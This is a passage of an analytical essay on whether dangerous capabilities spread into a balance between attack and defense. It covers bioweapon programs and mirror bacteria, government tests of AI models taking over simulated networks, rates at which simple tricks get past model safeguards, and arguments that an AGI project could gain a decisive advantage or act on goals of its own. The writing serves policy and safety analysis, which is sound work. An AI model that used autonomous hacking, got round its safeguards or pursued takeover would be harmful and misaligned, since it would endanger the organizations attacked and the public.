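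Yet there is no confirmed case of anyone deliberately starting an epidemic with an engineered pathogen. One explanation is that the work is much harder in practice than in theory. If so, the danger depends on how long the work remains difficult.

### Programs with money and staff

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, then secretly expanded what became the largest biological weapons program in history. At its height the program employed perhaps 60,000 people. It produced weapons, and in 1979 an accidental release from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk killed at least 66 people. But Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who interviewed former weapons scientists for *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), argues that the program achieved little for its size. When the government moved production of one weapon to a new plant in Kazakhstan, the plant took years to reproduce it, even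 with written instructions and experienced staff from the old site. Secrecy added to the difficulty because scientists in separate sections couldn't learn from one another's mistakes.

Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that killed people with sarin in Tokyo, had thousands of members, some with scientific training, and hundreds of millions of dollars. It tried several times in the early 1990s to spread germs or toxins but is not known to have killed anyone with them. In 1993 it sprayed bacteria from a Tokyo rooftop, but the strain was harmless. Richard Danzig and colleagues interviewed cult members in prison for a 2011 study and concluded that chemical weapons are easier for such a group to make than biological ones.

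Kathleen Vogel makes a similar case about newer science in *Phantom Menace or Looming Danger?* (2013). In 2002 a team in New York made poliovirus from its published genetic sequence. Vogel found that the work depended on skills the team had built up over years and that other laboratories struggled to reproduce, although many people had concluded that anyone with the sequence could make the virus. She and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley think a lack of such tacit knowledge limits weapon-makers far more than any shortage of published information does.

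The argument is persuasive about outsiders but not very reassuring about insiders. In 2001 someone mailed anthrax to American politicians and journalists, killing five people. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, an Army laboratory scientist who had worked with anthrax for years. He died before any trial, and a scientific panel later found that the laboratory evidence alone couldn't prove the case. If the FBI was right, the attacker already had the skills that Aum lacked.

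### What AI adds for a novice

Biologists can now buy kits, machines and services that do much of what they used to do by hand, so the work takes less skill. AI chatbots might also replace some of the advice that a beginner gets from a mentor. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report that several AI companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests couldn't rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

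*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a real laboratory. The study randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to use either the internet alone (76 people) or the internet and leading AI models without the companies' safety filters (77 people). Both groups worked without teachers for eight weeks on safe tasks that stood in for the steps of making a virus. Four people in the AI group (5.2 percent) and five in the internet-only group (6.6 percent) completed the core sequence of three tasks.

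Two more successes would have put the AI group ahead. Experts and experienced forecasters had expected success rates of 27 percent with AI and 12 percent without, so the work was harder than they thought. Because so few people succeeded, a trial of this size would have missed a true doubling of the odds about 64 percent of the time. Hong and colleagues therefore pooled the results from all the tasks afterward and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95 percent range was 0.74 to 2.62, where a value below 1 would mean that AI made success less likely.

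The AI group did get further, with a larger share completing 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. But both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any AI model, and the AI users thought less of their assistants in week eight than in week two. The preference for YouTube is consistent with Vogel's view, since some skills are easier to learn by watching someone's hands than by reading.

A real attempt would be harder than the trial, because participants didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory. But they had only eight weeks and used models from mid-2025 (GPT-5 was released about two weeks before the trial ended). No comparable trial with 2026 models seems to be public. The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 chatbots didn't give novices a virologist's skills, but poor evidence about today's chatbots.

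Even a small boost from AI could matter if many people tried to make a dangerous germ. Suppose 1,000 people each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of succeeding. The chance that at least one succeeds is 63 percent. It rises to 75 percent if AI multiplies each person's chance by 1.4, and to 93 percent if AI multiplies it by 2.6. With only ten people trying, the chance rises from 1 percent to 1.4 or 2.6 percent.

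### Publishing dangerous results

Biologists have argued for decades about whether to publish results that could help an attacker. In 2001 Australian researchers trying to control mouse plagues reported that they had accidentally made a mousepox virus that killed even some vaccinated mice. Mousepox doesn't infect people, but it is related to smallpox. Critics thought the paper showed attackers how to defeat a vaccine, while its defenders thought other scientists needed the warning. In 2004 a committee of the US National Research Council recommended that experts review seven kinds of risky experiment in advance, and the government set up a biosecurity advisory board.

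That board faced a harder case in 2011. Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin had each altered H5N1 bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as a stand-in for people. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections, though it rarely spread between people. In December the board asked both teams to publish their conclusions without the methods. Flu researchers around the world agreed to pause such work for 60 days, but the pause lasted a year.

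Supporters of full publication argued that health officials needed the details to recognize dangerous changes in wild viruses. The government also had no workable way to send the methods only to people who needed them, and reviewers and colleagues had already seen much of the work. In March 2012, after reading revised versions, the board voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's. The Dutch government made Fouchier apply for an export license before he could publish.

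Google's researchers could prove that they had an attack on elliptic-curve encryption without revealing it, but virologists have no equivalent method. Withholding a paper also comes too late to prevent a laboratory accident from releasing the virus, which already exists by then. Later American rules therefore focused on the experiments. The government began reviewing risky work that it funded in 2012, stopped paying for some of it in 2014, and lifted that pause in 2017 under a new review system. In May 2025 President Trump suspended funding for such dangerous experiments until officials wrote a stricter policy. Because these rules work mainly through federal money, they restrict private laboratories much less and most foreign ones not at all.

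No known attack has used either set of results. This is mildly reassuring, but it can't show that publication was safe, because few people have had both the skill and the desire to use them.

### Vaccines, detection and clean air

If someone releases an engineered germ, the damage depends on how fast people can adapt. Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020, and Britain approved the first fully tested vaccine 326 days later. The previous fastest vaccine, for mumps, took about four years. But some 1.5 million people had died before the approval, and by the end of 2021 fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose. The vaccine coalition CEPI wants to cut the time between sequence and vaccine to 100 days.

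Suppose a disease doubles every week and doctors discover it at 100 cases. If nothing slows it, there will be about 2 million cases 100 days later. Discovering it three weeks earlier would cut that to 250,000, so better detection can help as much as a faster vaccine. Laboratories can look for germs in sewage before hospitals notice anything. In 2022 British officials found poliovirus in London's sewage and offered children extra vaccinations before the virus had paralyzed anyone there. A monitoring network may take years to build. It can then raise an alarm within days, but only about germs its tests can recognize.

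Filters, ventilation and ultraviolet lamps work against any airborne germ, even a new one that nobody has recognized yet. If each patient would otherwise infect three others, an epidemic shrinks once these measures prevent more than two-thirds of infections. Builders would need years to equip most indoor spaces, but they could finish before an attack, so the adaptation time afterward would be close to zero. A soldier who already carried a good gas mask had the same advantage. But a building's owner pays the full cost of cleaning the air and gets only part of the benefit. Clean air also doesn't protect against germs in food, soil or water.

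Together, these defenses are a reasonable argument for the equilibrium view. An engineered flu could kill millions of people before the defenses took effect, but survivors would develop immunity and researchers would eventually produce vaccines.

### Bacteria in the mirror

Mirror bacteria are the clearest modern case in which scientists claim that no balance would form. Many of life's molecules have a handedness, like gloves. Natural proteins are built from left-handed building blocks and DNA from right-handed ones. In a mirror bacterium, which doesn't yet exist, all of these molecules would have the opposite handedness.

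According to *From mRNA stabilisation to mirror life*, George Church and Ed Regis proposed in *Regenesis* that mirror life could be a safe place for experiments because it wouldn't interact with other life. Church later joined 37 other scientists in warning against it. Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024) argue in *Confronting risks of mirror life* that the same isolation would make it dangerous. Some of them had hoped to build mirror bacteria, and most initially doubted the danger, which makes their warning more credible than one from lifelong opponents.

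The immune system recognizes germs largely by whether their shapes fit its own, as a right-hand glove fits a right hand. Bacteria constantly enter the body through small breaks in the skin and gut, and the immune system normally clears them. Adamala and colleagues fear that it would barely detect mirror bacteria, which could then multiply until they killed their host. Antibodies are more adaptable, and *Microbial Primer*, a scholarly introduction to the subject, explains that they should in principle be able to bind to mirror bacteria. But the body's early detection of germs helps start the antibody response, and mirror bacteria might escape that detection.

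Mirror bacteria might infect a very wide range of species, because plants and other animals also depend on handed molecules. The viruses that kill ordinary bacteria couldn't infect them, and many of the tiny predators that eat bacteria might be unable to digest them.

WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) explains that only a few existing antibiotics would work against mirror bacteria. Scientists could probably develop new drugs and vaccines for people, but they couldn't treat every threatened species. Hospital filters would still catch mirror bacteria, since filtering doesn't depend on molecular handedness, but filters can't protect a forest. The usual detection methods might also fail, so researchers are exploring alternatives, including the test described in *Circularly polarized luminescence as a contingency assay for 'mirror life' bio-hazards*, which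 uses circularly polarized light.

Critics of reasoning from one decisive discovery can fairly point out that no one can yet build a mirror bacterium. Adamala and colleagues themselves say that doing so would take large investments, major advances and probably at least a decade. After a successful release, though, the bacteria would reproduce and spread on their own. The criticism is therefore strong now but would be much weaker once the first mirror bacterium exists.

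### The case for waiting

Ting Zhu, a molecular biologist in Hangzhou, is the best-known critic of early restrictions. Zhu (2025) argues in *Nature* that mirror organisms are far beyond present science and that it is too early to halt research because of them. His group needed nearly four years to make one mirror protein fragment. Since 2016 it has been working on a simplified mirror version of the ribosome, the machine that builds a cell's proteins, and it is still years from finishing. Mirror molecules could become long-lasting drugs because the body breaks them down slowly.

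He also doubts that the biology is settled. Some of the sugars on a bacterium's surface are less uniform in their handedness than proteins, so a whole mirror bacterium might provoke a stronger immune response than isolated mirror molecules. It is also uncertain whether mirror bacteria could find enough food. Developments Today's *New modeling work does not end the argument over mirror life* describes a study, first reported by New Scientist, which found that they would struggle to do so in the wild. Adamala and colleagues had argued that nutrients with no handedness are common enough to feed them.

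Speakers at a US workshop in September 2025 held a similar range of views. One concluded that significant evidence for judging the threat is lacking, according to the proceedings, *Mirror Image Biology* (National Academies, 2026). Researchers can fill some of the gaps by testing how immune cells respond to harmless mirror molecules, but they can't test the main claim without building a mirror bacterium.

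That uncertainty is a poor reason to build mirror bacteria. Even a 1 percent chance that they would kill half of humanity would mean about 40 million expected deaths. Chemists can also make useful mirror molecules without them. Zhu himself says that a ban on creating dangerous organisms should be uncontroversial. He and Adamala's group mainly disagree about how early in the research restrictions should begin.

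The mirror ribosome is a difficult case because Zhu expects it to speed up drug discovery, while WHO notes that some scientists regard it as a red line. Adamala and colleagues would prohibit a complete set of mirror genes or proteins but put no new limits on research into individual molecules.

Zhu proposes a later checkpoint, the first natural-handed cell that scientists build from separate parts. A mirror version would be much harder to build, so he thinks governments would still have time to act. Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026), in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, reply that there are few reliable warning signs and that by the first success it might be too late for any defense. Past diplomacy supports them. Governments resolved in January 1946 to deal with atomic energy, but the partial test ban came only in 1963 and the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1970 (Carnegie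 Endowment, 2025). Unless the gap between Zhu's checkpoint and a mirror cell is that long, negotiators would have to start before the checkpoint, which they could do without stopping his research.

### Can scientists decline a discovery?

Adamala told reporters that almost everyone who had been interested in building mirror cells has agreed not to, according to Slashdot's *Scientists Discuss Next Steps to Prevent Dangerous 'Mirror Life' Research*. ECOticias reports that two American funders, the Sloan Foundation and Renaissance Philanthropy, won't pay for such work.

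Official bodies have acted more slowly. WHO wrote in February 2026 that mirror life could plausibly cause catastrophic harm and that there was still time to prevent it. In March, *Mirror Life*, from the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, called for a global forum to define red lines. Neither document is binding, and governments have yet to set out their own policies, according to RAND's *Principles for Communicating the Risks of Mirror Life*.

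In 1974 biologists paused some experiments that moved genes between species, and most resumed under safety rules after a conference in California the following year. Zhu compares limits on mirror research to a ban on gene cloning before anyone had used it to make insulin. The 1974 pause did little lasting harm, though, since insulin from engineered bacteria reached patients in 1982. But that pause was temporary, and preventing mirror life would require a lasting halt.

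The Soviet program shows that a government may break a promise nobody can check. Moscow broke its promise because it thought biological weapons would be useful. Mirror bacteria would be much less useful to a sensible government, because it couldn't protect its own people or crops from them, and having its own wouldn't make the country any safer. Kalra and colleagues therefore want the United States to commit to not creating mirror life, even if it suspects a rival of trying. It would have been very hard to ask Truman for a similar commitment. They also advise against secret research, because it could start the race it was meant to guard against.

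A government or scientist might still go ahead after deciding that the warnings are wrong or the risks manageable. Kalra and colleagues also worry about people who mistake mirror life for a weapon they could control. As with the cable enzyme, the chance that somebody makes mirror life grows with the number of people who can. The UN board expects further progress to make the work cheaper and easier, so an agreement among today's few specialists won't be enough for long. Adamala and colleagues propose keeping the number of capable laboratories small by restricting the last steps and considering checks on who buys specialized ingredients.

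## AI systems that find software flaws

Very few laboratories could attempt to build mirror bacteria, but an AI model is a computer file that anyone can copy once its developer publishes it. In April 2026, a model took over a simulated company network from start to finish for the first time in British government tests. By that summer, people could download a model that occasionally did the same. Defenders also use such models to find and repair flaws before an attack, so their spread is now a test of whether wide access to a capability leads to a balance.

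### From flaw to patch

A software flaw is a mistake in a program that lets someone do what its makers didn't intend, such as read another customer's files. A researcher who finds one normally tells the maker privately and agrees to wait before publishing. Google's security team usually gives makers 90 days. The maker writes a correction, called a patch, checks that it doesn't break anything else, and releases it. Every user then has to install it.

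A patch also shows attackers where the flaw was, so its release can increase the danger to users who are slow to install it. Microsoft patched a serious flaw in Windows on March 14, 2017. A program called WannaCry used that flaw to spread around the world 59 days later, and British hospitals with unpatched computers had to cancel thousands of appointments. The US National Security Agency had reportedly known about the flaw for years and kept it secret for its own use, until someone stole its tools and published them.

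Suppose a hospital takes 20 days to install a patch, and attackers need 30 days after the patch's release to work out how to use the flaw it fixes. The hospital is safe. If AI cuts the attackers' time to one day, the same hospital is exposed for 19 days. Many organizations are much slower. Verizon's 2024 *Data Breach Investigations Report* found that organizations took about 55 days to fix half of the flaws that attackers were known to be using, and that about 8 percent were still open after a year.

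### What the models can do

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests models on simulated networks. One network, The Last Ones, has about 20 computers. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Anthropic's model became the first to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

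AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that in May a newer version finished the first network in 6 of 10 attempts. With so few attempts, the difference could be chance. Given nine successes between two equally good versions, the newer one would do at least this much better about 18 percent of the time. But the newer version also finished a second network, on which the earlier one had failed, in 3 of 10 attempts, so the improvement is probably real.

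AISI also estimates how long a task the best models can complete 80 percent of the time, measuring length by the time a human expert would need. In November 2025 it thought this length was doubling every 8 months, but by February 2026 it had revised its estimate to 4.7 months. Starting from 16-minute tasks, the best models would reach 45-minute tasks after a year at the slower rate and 94-minute tasks at the faster one. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. AISI doesn't know whether they mark a new trend, partly because only six of its tasks take an expert eight hours or more. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a separate study by Lyptus Research, which estimates a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024.

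The Last Ones is an easy target because it has a planted route to full control and no defenders. AISI therefore spent five months building a harder network, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no planted route. AISI expected no model released in 2026 to solve it. In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that the two OpenAI models had solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 12 times out of 12. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. A typical run took about 15 hours and cost $168.

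Mathur explains in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a setup mistake let the Astra models start further inside the network than AISI intended. AISI had also switched off the models' safeguards, and no security staff were watching for intruders. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) quotes the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) as saying it is possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own. The NCSC doesn't think the test proves that the models could get past a capable security team.

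*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports similar results from challenges on real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63 percent of the easy challenges and 39 percent of the hard ones, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14 percent and 17 percent. Neither model solved any in the most difficult category.

### A lag of about half a year

Developers of closed models keep them on their own computers, where they can refuse requests and ban users. Once a developer publishes the numbers that make up an open-weight model, nobody can recall it, and anyone can download it, remove its safeguards and run it in private.

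In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared two leading open-weight models with earlier closed ones and estimated a lag of 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The Chinese model GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier on short tasks, but only one released almost seven months earlier on simulated networks. DeepSeek V4-Pro was five months behind on the short tasks and did worse than GLM-5.2 on The Last Ones, one of the simulated networks.

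| Model | Released | Type | Average steps completed, out of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | Closed | 16 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | Closed | 22 |
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | Open-weight | 11 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | Open-weight | 17 |

The figure for Kimi K3 comes from a joint British and American test, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*. Kimi K3 also finished the whole network once in ten attempts. The first success by an open model came only about three months after the first by a closed model. Kimi K3 completed about as many steps on average as Opus 4.6, which was five months older. Kimi K3 was much further behind on the hardest part of another test, where models had to turn known browser flaws into working attacks. The best American models achieved the most serious result in an average of 20 of 41 cases, and Kimi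 K3 achieved it in none.

Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* attributes the remaining gap more to difficulty in sustaining a long operation than to missing knowledge. A model's unreliability offers only partial protection if an attacker can easily try many times. A model that succeeds on average in one of ten independent attempts has a 90 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 22 attempts. But each failed attempt against a real company might set off an alarm.

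Later estimates of the lag are close to AISI's. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the lag at 6 to 7 months for GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2. In December the NCSC put the lag at 4 to 6 months and expected open models to match Astra's hacking ability during 2027.

### What defenders did with the time

AISI calls the lag preparation time for defenders with access to the best closed models. Anthropic tried to use this time by not releasing Mythos Preview to the public. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave the model to selected defenders through Project Glasswing, and that they found more than 10,000 flaws in important software.

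They also report that the head start is over. In their tests, simple tricks got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time, and they consider it about as capable of building attacks as Mythos Preview. They work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM's developer and has reason to present restricted release as the responsible choice. Barry's estimate differs from theirs by a matter of weeks. It would put GLM-5.3 slightly behind Mythos Preview, since a model that was available by mid-September and at least six months behind would match closed models from mid-March or earlier.

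A flaw remains useful to attackers until users install the patch, and it is unclear how many of the 10,000 flaws found had reached that stage by September. Mythos Preview was about 160 days old when American officials published their own assessment of GLM-5.3. If a defender found a flaw on the first day, the maker took the full 90 days to patch it, and half of users installed the patch within another 55 days, half were still exposed on day 145. For a flaw found two months later, the patch would have been out for only about ten days when the assessment was published.

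Many software makers are faster than this, and browsers update themselves overnight. But Verizon's 55-day figure covers flaws already under attack, which people presumably fix first. Receiving many reports at once can also delay repairs. If volunteers who maintain a free program receive 200 reports and can fix five a week, the last patch comes out after 40 weeks. A head start of four to seven months is therefore long enough for well-run organizations but too short for many others. The NCSC now advises fixing flaws within hours.

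AI's effect on losses from cyberattacks is uncertain. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports recent AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department. Engadget reports that some online services of Britain's Department for Work and Pensions were down for days after such an attack. Hackers broke into governments long before AI could help them, so a few prominent cases can't show whether total losses have risen. Victims also hide attacks or fail to notice them, and no one can count the attacks that patches prevent.

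### Why the leaders stay ahead, and when it doesn't help

A model from 2023 explains how defenders can keep an advantage while capabilities spread. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe the performance *p* that a developer gets from spending *i* dollars on computing as

*p* = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*)),

where *f*ₕ is the number of operations the money buys and *f*ₐ is the performance that the training method gets out of those operations. Both improve over time. The computing power that a dollar buys in AI chips has doubled about every two years, and between 2012 and 2022 better methods halved the computing needed for one image-recognition task every nine months. Together, these rates would make a given performance about 3.6 times cheaper each year.

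As a result, more people can afford any given level of performance, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. Everyone also gets more performance for the same money, which they call the performance effect.

In a made-up example, each additional point of performance costs ten times as much as the one before. A company with $1 billion reaches 9 points, and a group with $10 million reaches 7. A model needs 9 points to break into an ordinary company's network. Once costs have fallen a hundredfold, which would take about three and a half years at the rate above, the group reaches 9 points and can attack. But the company now reaches 11 and has had models of 9 points or more since the start. If it shared those models with defenders, they could already have found and patched the flaws that a 9-point model can find.

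The lag is about half a year rather than three and a half years, because people who use open-weight models don't have to train them. The developers of GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 paid for the computing and then gave the models away. Pilz and colleagues treat such releases as a separate way for capabilities to spread that lets people avoid the training cost entirely.

The leader's advantage also disappears if performance has a ceiling. If a model with 10 points already finds every flaw in a program, the company's extra billions add nothing, and the group catches up once costs have fallen a thousandfold. This isn't necessarily bad for defenders, because in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model of hacking the attacker has the fewest flaws left to use when both sides find nearly all of them. But that result assumes the defender patches everything it finds. When both sides find the same flaws at the same time,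 the outcome depends on how quickly people install patches, and a better model helps much less with that.

A better model also protects nobody if the task strongly favors attack. Pilz and colleagues suggest biotechnology as a possible case. An example in computing is a hospital scanner whose manufacturer has gone out of business. The best model may find the flaw first, but nobody is left to patch it, so the hospital can only disconnect the scanner or buy a new one. Pilz and colleagues therefore want governments to watch for such capabilities early and be ready to restrict their spread.

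### Should developers publish?

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe argue that whether publishing research helps defenders more than attackers depends partly on whether attackers would have learned the same thing anyway, how well each side can use it, and whether a good fix exists and can reach everyone who needs it. Publishing a software flaw often helps defenders, because attackers may find it themselves and one patch can protect every user. Shevlane and Dafoe warn AI researchers not to assume the same of their own work.

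Their warning applies well to GLM-5.3. When a researcher publishes a flaw after 90 days, a patch usually exists, but a developer that publishes a model capable of finding thousands of flaws lets attackers find unpatched ones. But the owner of a small website or a hospital in a poor country was unlikely to be invited into Project Glasswing, and an open model may be the only kind they can use. Open models are also cheaper. On short tasks that both models always solved, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and Opus 4.6 cost $15.17.

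Attackers can still misuse a closed model. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in a test of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden hacking help, up from 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If attempts were independent, someone who made ten would have a 59 percent chance of succeeding at least once. But OpenAI can monitor accounts and apply stricter limits to suspicious ones, which nobody can do with a copy of GLM-5.3 on a private computer. Delaying publication of a model's weights by a few months, and using that time to patch the flaws the model finds, would preserve more of the benefit of publishing them than a permanent ban would.

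### Who gains more from the same tool

*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) collects nine arguments that hacking favors attackers and nine that it favors defenders. Attackers need only one success and can choose whom to strike and when. Defenders design the network, can watch what happens inside it, and can put several barriers in an attacker's way. Lohn considered how AI might change each of these, along with 48 other features of cyber conflict, and found no single answer. AI should improve some of these factors for defenders and worsen others.

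The balance is hard to judge partly because people measure it in different ways. Spending, damage and inconvenience can move in different directions, and Lohn notes that estimates of the cost of an attack differ by a factor of up to a million. The balance also depends on the defender, since a large bank has security staff on duty day and night and a small firm may have none.

Spending on AI may become the deciding factor. Models find more flaws when they run for longer, and in the Lyptus study five times as much computing raised one model's range from tasks of about 3 hours to tasks of about 10 hours. Drew Breunig, quoted by the software developer Willison (2026), concludes that making a system secure now means spending more on finding its flaws than attackers will spend on exploiting them. Defenders can share this cost. If 1,000 companies use the same program, they can match an attacker's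 $100,000 for $100 each, and one patch protects them all. They can't share the cost of finding mistakes in how each company has set up its own network, and Zero Energy suggests that AI can exploit those as well.

### How it could turn out

The best hope for a balance between attackers and defenders is that software makers can run the strongest models on their own code before they sell it. Flaws fixed at that stage never reach users, so nobody has to install a patch. Older programs still have many flaws, but a program that nobody changes has a limited number, and each fix leaves fewer. Attackers would increasingly have to rely on tricking employees and breaking into neglected machines. This would take years, and programmers are meanwhile using AI to write a great deal of new code that somebody has to check.

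A person who expects the first holder to win would argue that attacks are cheap. At $168 each, successful attacks on 10,000 networks would cost a government about $1.7 million, and it might finish most of them before rivals had a comparable model. It would need computers rather than the thousands of trained crews that the general with the cable enzyme needed. But AISI's tests included no security staff to notice the intruder, and breaking in isn't enough to win. The British still needed ships and aircraft to use what they read in German messages. An intruder who starts switching off power stations also reveals the attack, and the victim can disconnect its networks, restore backups or retaliate with bombs.

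The spread of these tools could lead to ruin even if nobody has a lead. If open models can match Astra in 2027 and a large share of organizations still take two months to install a patch, criminals will have a long list of easy targets every week. Most attacks would damage one organization for days or weeks, as at the Department for Work and Pensions, and society can survive a great many of those. The greater danger comes from software that many organizations share. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and grounded thousands of flights. That was an accident, and the company withdrew the update within 80 minutes. An attacker who sent out a harmful update would try to make the damage permanent and would probably target the backups too.

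## Advanced AI as a decisive discovery

An AI model that breaks into networks is one powerful tool, but a system that could do almost any mental work could also do scientific research and so produce many new tools. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI that matches people across a wide range of mental tasks, and superintelligence means AI that far surpasses them at nearly all of these. A government with a superintelligence might be able to surprise its rivals with something new every week, while the general with the cable enzyme can do so only once.

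### A lead nobody can catch

Bostrom argued in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* that the first project to build a superintelligent system might gain a decisive strategic advantage, which he defined as a level of advantages "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination" (quoted in Sytsma 2026, *Decisive Economic Advantage*). Whether it would depends largely on how long AI takes to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If that takes days or weeks, the first project will probably finish before the second one starts. If it takes decades, rivals have time to copy, spy and catch up. In past technology races the runner-up was usually between a few months and a few years behind, so a transition lasting months might or might not give the first project a decisive lead.

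Bostrom wrote the speed of the transition as a ratio:

rate of improvement = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance.

Optimization power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Once the AI does most of the work of improving itself, each improvement also adds to that effort. If recalcitrance stays constant, the system's capability grows exponentially. If improvement gets easier, growth is faster than exponential, and if it gets harder quickly enough, growth slows even though the effort is increasing.

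He also responded to those who cite American restraint in 1945–49. Governments hesitate because of voters, allies, disloyal subordinates, conscience and fear of failure. An AI pursuing its own goals might have few of these reasons to hold back, so Truman's behavior is weak evidence of what it would do, though better evidence of what a government that owns the AI would do.

### Yudkowsky and Hanson

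In late 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who studies the risks of AI, and the economist Robin Hanson debated the matter at length on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. Yudkowsky thought a single AI project could go from unremarkable to overwhelming in weeks or even hours. One of his reasons was that human brains are only three or four times the size of chimpanzee brains and have much the same parts, yet only humans build cities and rockets. He concluded that modest changes to a mind can greatly increase what it can do. He also argued that people have improved their tools for thousands of years while keeping the same brains, whereas an AI could improve the mind that does the inventing.

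In a book chapter published that year, he compared this to the first nuclear reactor, in which each fission set off an average of 1.0006 more. After 10,000 rounds, a reaction with that average has grown about 400-fold, while one with an average of 0.9994 has almost died out. AI research might likewise look ordinary until each improvement led to slightly more than one further improvement, and then accelerate sharply.

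Hanson replied that innovation consists mostly of many small improvements by different people in different places. A mind needs vast knowledge of the world as well as a clever design, and no small team can supply all that knowledge. Improvements also spread, because companies sell products, employees change jobs and rivals take products apart. His test case was Douglas Engelbart, who set out in the 1960s to build computer tools that would help his team build better tools. In 1968 the team demonstrated the mouse, linked documents and shared editing on screen. But it didn't pull ahead of the rest of the world. Its ideas spread to Xerox and Apple, and other people made most of the money from them.

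Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's loop was too weak. A better text editor speeds up only a small part of an engineer's work and doesn't make the engineer any smarter. His reply is reasonable, but it makes his theory harder to test, since any loop that fails can be called too weak.

Hanson also thought change could be fast. The world economy doubled about every thousand years in the age of farming and about every fifteen years in the industrial age, and he thought it might one day double in months or weeks. But he expected many competing firms to share in that growth. The two men disagreed mainly about whether one project could keep the gains to itself.

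Both views have since found some support. Training today's models took enormous amounts of text and computing power, and several companies build models of similar strength, as Hanson would have expected. But one general design learns to write code, translate and do mathematics, which is closer to what Yudkowsky had in mind. The main question is still open because it concerns a future time when AI does most of the research on its successors.

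### Wonder weapons and the battlefield

In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, Mitre (2025), a vice president at the research organization RAND, asked American senators what the government would do if a company announced a model equal to a million top programmers. He warned that AGI might suddenly produce a "wonder weapon", such as a cyberattack so effective that the victim couldn't launch one in return. He added that leaders' beliefs about such a weapon could matter as much as the weapon itself. Van Evera made a similar argument about the offense-defense balance.

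The political scientist Alex Weisiger (2025) thinks people overestimate what a military AGI could do. Weisiger's essay for the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, considers greater intelligence and greater speed separately.

Intelligence achieves less in war than in science because the enemy tries to be unpredictable. Suppose an attacker can take either of two roads and the defender can block only one. If the defender chooses by flipping a coin, even a very intelligent attacker gets through only half the time. Weisiger gives the example of Germany's conquest of France in 1940, when French and British generals could have cut off the German army if they had understood its plan sooner. An AGI might have found the same plan, but the plan would still have been a gamble. Against well-prepared defenses, an attacker loses many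 lives even by the least deadly route.

Speed gives a larger advantage, and Weisiger accepts that fast drone swarms could overwhelm local defenses. In Ukraine, however, each side has answered the other's drones with jamming and nets. Anything that works becomes the enemy's main target, so an army needs a constant supply of replacements. Factory output therefore limits how much an AGI can do. Even a complete battlefield victory might not produce the political result the winner wants. The United States had plenty of military power in Afghanistan and Iraq but couldn't impose the governments it preferred.

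Some of Weisiger's claims are too confident. He says AI has no reliable way into computers cut off from outside networks, but around 2009 the Stuxnet program got into an isolated Iranian enrichment plant, probably on someone's portable drive. His most important claim is that nuclear weapons will still protect the countries that have them. He bases this on a world in which the weapons are easier to hide than to find and easier to launch than to stop.

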